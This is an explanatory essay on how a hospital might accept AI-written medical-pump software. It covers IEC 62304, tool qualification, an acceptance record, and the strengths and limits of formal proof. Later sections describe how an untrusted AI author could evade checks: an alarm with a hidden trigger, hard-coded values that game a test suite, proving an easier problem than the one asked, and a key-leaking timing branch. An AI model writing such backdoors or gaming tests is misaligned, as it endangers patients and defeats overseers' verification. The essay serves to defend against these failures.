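IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sorts software into classes A, B and C according to the harm a failure could cause. A painkiller pump belongs in C because an overdose can kill. *Vibe coding in medical devices*, by the vendor BioT, lists what a manufacturer has to maintain, including requirements, a design, a hazard analysis and a table tracing each requirement to its tests. BioT adds that people must review and verify AI-written code like any other. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers may consider protection outside the software when choosing the class. An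 independent monitor on the motor could therefore reduce what the standard requires of the controller.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, endorses IEC 62304 in its guidance on what to submit about device software, according to Innolitics' *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023). A newer FDA guidance on software assurance doesn't apply to the software in the pump. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* points out that it covers software used to make devices and excludes software inside them.

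Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* reports that many regulatory consultants believe code no person has read can never get FDA clearance. The title suggests that Innolitics, which sells advice on getting clearance, disagrees.

### Does the AI need qualification?

Safety standards require tool qualification, which means showing that a development tool is dependable enough for its job. How much they require depends on what would happen if the tool made a mistake. Under ISO 26262, the criteria are whether a mistake could put an error into the product or let one through, and how likely later steps are to catch it. If later steps would almost certainly catch it, the tool needs no qualification.

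The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but people who rely on the output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is EASA's stated approach and not yet a rule.

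Standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026. However, much of this work concerns AI that runs inside a product, which is a different problem from AI that only wrote the pump's code. For example, BSI, the British standards body, lists a draft of the next IEC 61508 that covers one class of AI algorithms directly and another only with additional requirements from ISO 22440.

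EASA's wording suggests a practical route for such code, which is to verify the output instead of qualifying the language model that wrote it. Qualifying the model would be very hard because its behaviour is difficult to predict and changes with every version. Verifying its output is easier, but a proof of P1 doesn't do this *fully*, because it verifies only one property and doesn't show whether the controller is Trim or Idle. The exemption makes sense only if the specification and the other evidence together cover everything in the output that could do serious harm.

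The verification also has to be independent. De Moura considers it a conflict of interest for the same vendor to provide both the AI and the verification, and wants a verifier that no single vendor controls. The verifier then becomes the tool whose mistakes might go unnoticed, so qualification should focus on it. A small kernel is far more realistic to qualify than a language model.

### An acceptance record for the pump

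By this stage the hospital has proofs, test reports, reviews and measurements from several departments. An acceptance record puts them in one table. Each row contains one claim, and one named person is responsible for it. The hospital accepts a row only if the worst program that fits the evidence could not do serious harm through anything the evidence leaves unchecked. It accepts the pump only if it accepts every row.

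In version A, an AI wrote the controller in SPARK, and the hospital wrote the specification. The controller runs on its own chip, and its only output is the proposed dose. A monitor on a second chip keeps the log, sends the controller the size and age of recent doses, and enforces P1. A separate timer starts the motor after a fixed delay. The alarm for blocked tubes and empty syringes comes from the pump's manufacturer and runs on a third chip.

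| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining gap | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient gets at most 10 units in any hour (P1) | Proof for the monitor; weighing tests with every approved syringe; syringe sensor | The clock is accurate, the tube is open, and every motor command passes through the monitor | The sensor may misread a syringe | Clinical engineer | Accept |
| Each dose is the smaller of the request and what remains under the limit (P3) | SPARK proof confirmed by two solvers; the specification rejects Idle and Surge | The monitor supplies correct figures, and the compiler is correct | P3 sets no deadline | Verification engineer | Accept, given the next row |
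| Every request gets a prompt answer | Proof of termination; timing tests; a late answer sounds the alarm and shuts the controller out | The timer works | The controller can stop answering once | Systems engineer | Accept, because a nurse can take over |
| The controller affects nothing except the dose | No network, no clock and no connection to the alarm | The wiring matches the drawing | Power use could carry a signal | Hardware engineer | Accept, because a spy would need equipment at the bedside |
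| A nurse learns of a blocked tube or an empty syringe | The manufacturer's alarm; 200 tests with blocked tubes and 200 with empty syringes | The sensors work, and a nurse can hear the alarm | Rare accidental faults | Clinical engineer | Accept |
| Ten units an hour is a safe limit | Review by two clinicians | Staff have checked the patient's weight and other drugs | Unusual patients | Senior clinician | Accept |

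Every row has a gap, and the hospital accepts version A because its staff can explain why each gap is tolerable. The table also shows that the proof of P3 needs the strictest checking. If that proof were wrong, the monitor would still cap the dose, but it wouldn't stop Idle, and it would let Surge deliver 10 unrequested units every hour.

Now suppose the manufacturer wants to save a chip and has the AI move the alarm into the controller. This is version B. The dose code hasn't changed, and the proofs of P1 and P3 still pass. The AI has also proved that the alarm code has no run-time errors and always finishes. In tests, the alarm sounded at all 200 blockages and all 200 empty syringes. The move affects several rows of the record, including these:

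| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining gap | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse learns of a blocked tube or an empty syringe | Proof that the alarm code runs without errors and finishes; 400 successful tests | The author wrote an honest alarm | No property requires the alarm to sound | Clinical engineer | Refuse |
| The patient gets at most 10 units in any hour (P1) | As before | The tube is open, which only the author's own code now checks | Drug can build up behind a blockage and reach the patient all at once | Clinical engineer | Refuse |

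The hospital should refuse version B, even though every proof passes and nobody has found a fault in it. It may have no faults, but if the tests involved 2,000 requests in all, an alarm that goes silent after the ten-thousandth request would have produced the same evidence. The tests provide almost no evidence against a trigger that the author chose, though they provide some against accidental faults, since an alarm that failed at random in 1.5% of blockages would pass 200 tests only about one time in twenty.

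The change to the P1 row is easier to overlook. The proof of P1 has always assumed that the tube is open, and in version A an independent alarm checked that assumption. After an edit that didn't touch the dose code, the untrusted author's code now does this check.

The hospital could ask for a new property, for example that the alarm sounds within two seconds whenever the pressure has been too high for three seconds. It would have to test that property for gaps, obtain the proof and add similar properties for the empty syringe, which is much more work than putting the third chip back.

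### What the evidence costs

Verification has always been expensive in safety-critical work, with or without proofs. Moy and Ledinot report that aviation projects can spend up to seven times more on it than on other development activities. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* puts the original proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at 20 person-years and that of CompCert, a compiler, at six. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler code. Thorough testing is also expensive. Diminished Capacity gives the example of SQLite, a small database with 155,000 lines of code and about 92 million lines of tests.

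AI has made proofs much cheaper to write. For Signal's cryptographic library, for example, the model fees were a few hundred dollars. Metz, in The New York Times, describes start-ups that hope to verify an application in hours or days instead of years. De Moura expects that certifying aircraft, cars and medical devices could take weeks instead of years.

That forecast seems too optimistic if only the proofs get faster. Suppose a project takes ten months: two for the specification, six for the proofs, and two for review and for testing the assumptions. If the proofs took no time, the project would still take four months. Cutting that to a few weeks would require much faster specification and review, which an acceptor can't leave to an untrusted author. AI can help with these, for instance by searching for the worst program, but somebody still has to decide what the pump should do.

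Proof saves the most work when code changes often. Dassault-Aviation tried it on the flight control software of its Falcon jets, to show that abnormal inputs cannot violate the program's internal assumptions. Moy and Ledinot estimate that setting up the analysis took about a person-month, as did the manual analysis it could replace, which engineers had to repeat for every release. By that estimate, proof would save about a person-month on every release after the first. An AI may well revise a program far more often than Dassault does, which strengthens the case for checks that run automatically.

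Other evidence is sometimes a better use of effort than proof. Containment takes less effort when all the harm has to pass through one point, as it does at the pump's motor. Claims about the physical world need measurement no matter what anyone proves. Proof is worth the effort when the property is short and a violation might depend on an input that tests would never reach.

### How much trust a proof can carry

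De Moura argues for relying on proof because code review and testing are weaker safeguards. AI code is usually good enough that people stop reading it carefully, and a determined adversary can study the tests and plant bugs that evade them. A formal specification defines correctness independently of the AI, and a proof covers every input. In research cited by Brun and colleagues, people who received incorrect generated code often chose to use it, which supports De Moura's worry about reviewers.

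In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that we stop deploying the most powerful neural networks directly and instead use them to discover algorithms, which the networks would then write out as ordinary programs with proofs. He compares this to asking a scientist who has invented a way to steer a rocket to write the program, instead of putting the scientist at the controls. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but he says that 300 lines of Python can check one.

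The comparison works well for a rocket, whose destination is easy to state, and less well for tasks that people can recognise as done properly but can't define. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into verified code, but he offers no evidence for this in the talk. Even if he is right, the 300 lines check only that the program meets the specification.

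*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024 by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, was an earlier and more ambitious proposal. It called for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves an AI system will meet that specification. The British research agency ARIA took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme. Two of the co-authors, Tegmark and Clark Barrett, have since also pursued the narrower goal of verified software. Barrett co-founded &Truth, one of the start-ups in Metz's article.

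The narrower goal leaves out much of the world model, probably the hardest part, but an acceptor still needs a world model. In the pump's record, it appears in the column of assumptions about tubes, syringes and nurses, and people have to check those assumptions by measurement.

Critics hold that the harms people care about most are hard to state formally. Metz writes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application. Specialists in verification partly agree. Moy and Ledinot say that errors found in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code, and that formal methods can't establish whether engineers have captured a system's safety needs correctly.

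Diminished Capacity accepts all this but still defends proof, comparing it to a ratchet. People will discover properties they forgot to specify, but once they add and prove one, it holds through every later change. Tests don't guarantee this, because an edit can break an old requirement in a way the old tests miss.

Adding forgotten properties to the specification as they are discovered works well for accidental faults. Against a hostile author, it works only if the hospital can withstand the failures that reveal the first few. If the first forgotten property is the one that keeps a patient alive, adding it after the failure is too late to save her. The method therefore needs containment, so that forgotten properties come to light through minor incidents.

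Researchers also disagree about letting AI write the specifications. Brun and colleagues envision a model that questions the user, shows examples of what a draft allows, and turns the answers into formal requirements. People often don't know what they want until they see an example, so this could produce better specifications than a clinician and an engineer would write without it. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on the seL4 proof, have warned that AI-written specifications can give a false sense of security.

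The warning matters most when one model writes both the specification and the code, because the two can then share an omission, as Clover's three texts could. A proof is worse than no proof if it leads someone to skip a review. Brun and colleagues' method avoids some of this danger because the user keeps answering questions about concrete behaviour. The method would be safer still if a different model asked the questions.

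### Can an author game a proof?

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". His example is a C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks and that, he says, contains hard-coded values whose only purpose is to satisfy its test suite. An author can learn which inputs any fixed set of tests uses and treat them specially. This strategy fails when the author must prove a theorem about every C program, because no finite list of prepared answers covers them all.

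An author could instead game the checker by getting it to accept something that doesn't prove the acceptor's statement. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns of a common version, in which a model rewrites a problem into an easier one and proves that without showing that the two are equivalent. An acceptor who has kept their own formal statement can detect the switch by comparing it with the statement that was proved. Apart from bugs in kernels and solvers, an acceptor who follows the full checking procedure can make de Moura's claim nearly true in this sense.

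If the hospital instead describes the problem in plain language and lets the model formalise it, there is no earlier formal statement to compare against, and the easier problem becomes the specification. The proof is valid and will pass every check. The model has used the specification gap without deceiving the checker, as did the program that answered LC0033 with an empty list.

De Moura gives the example of an AI that rewrites a library for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and plants a branch that depends on the secret key. The code passes every test, but an attacker can learn the key by measuring how long the code takes to run. Trying to prove that the code runs in constant time would expose the branch at once, provided that the specification requires this property.

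Diminished Capacity notes that designers of cryptographic devices didn't know they needed to guard against leaks through timing and power use until Paul Kocher discovered that either can reveal a device's key. Before then, a careful team would have specified only the correct output for every input. An author who already knew of the attack could have given them a library that leaked every key, along with a valid proof that it met their specification.
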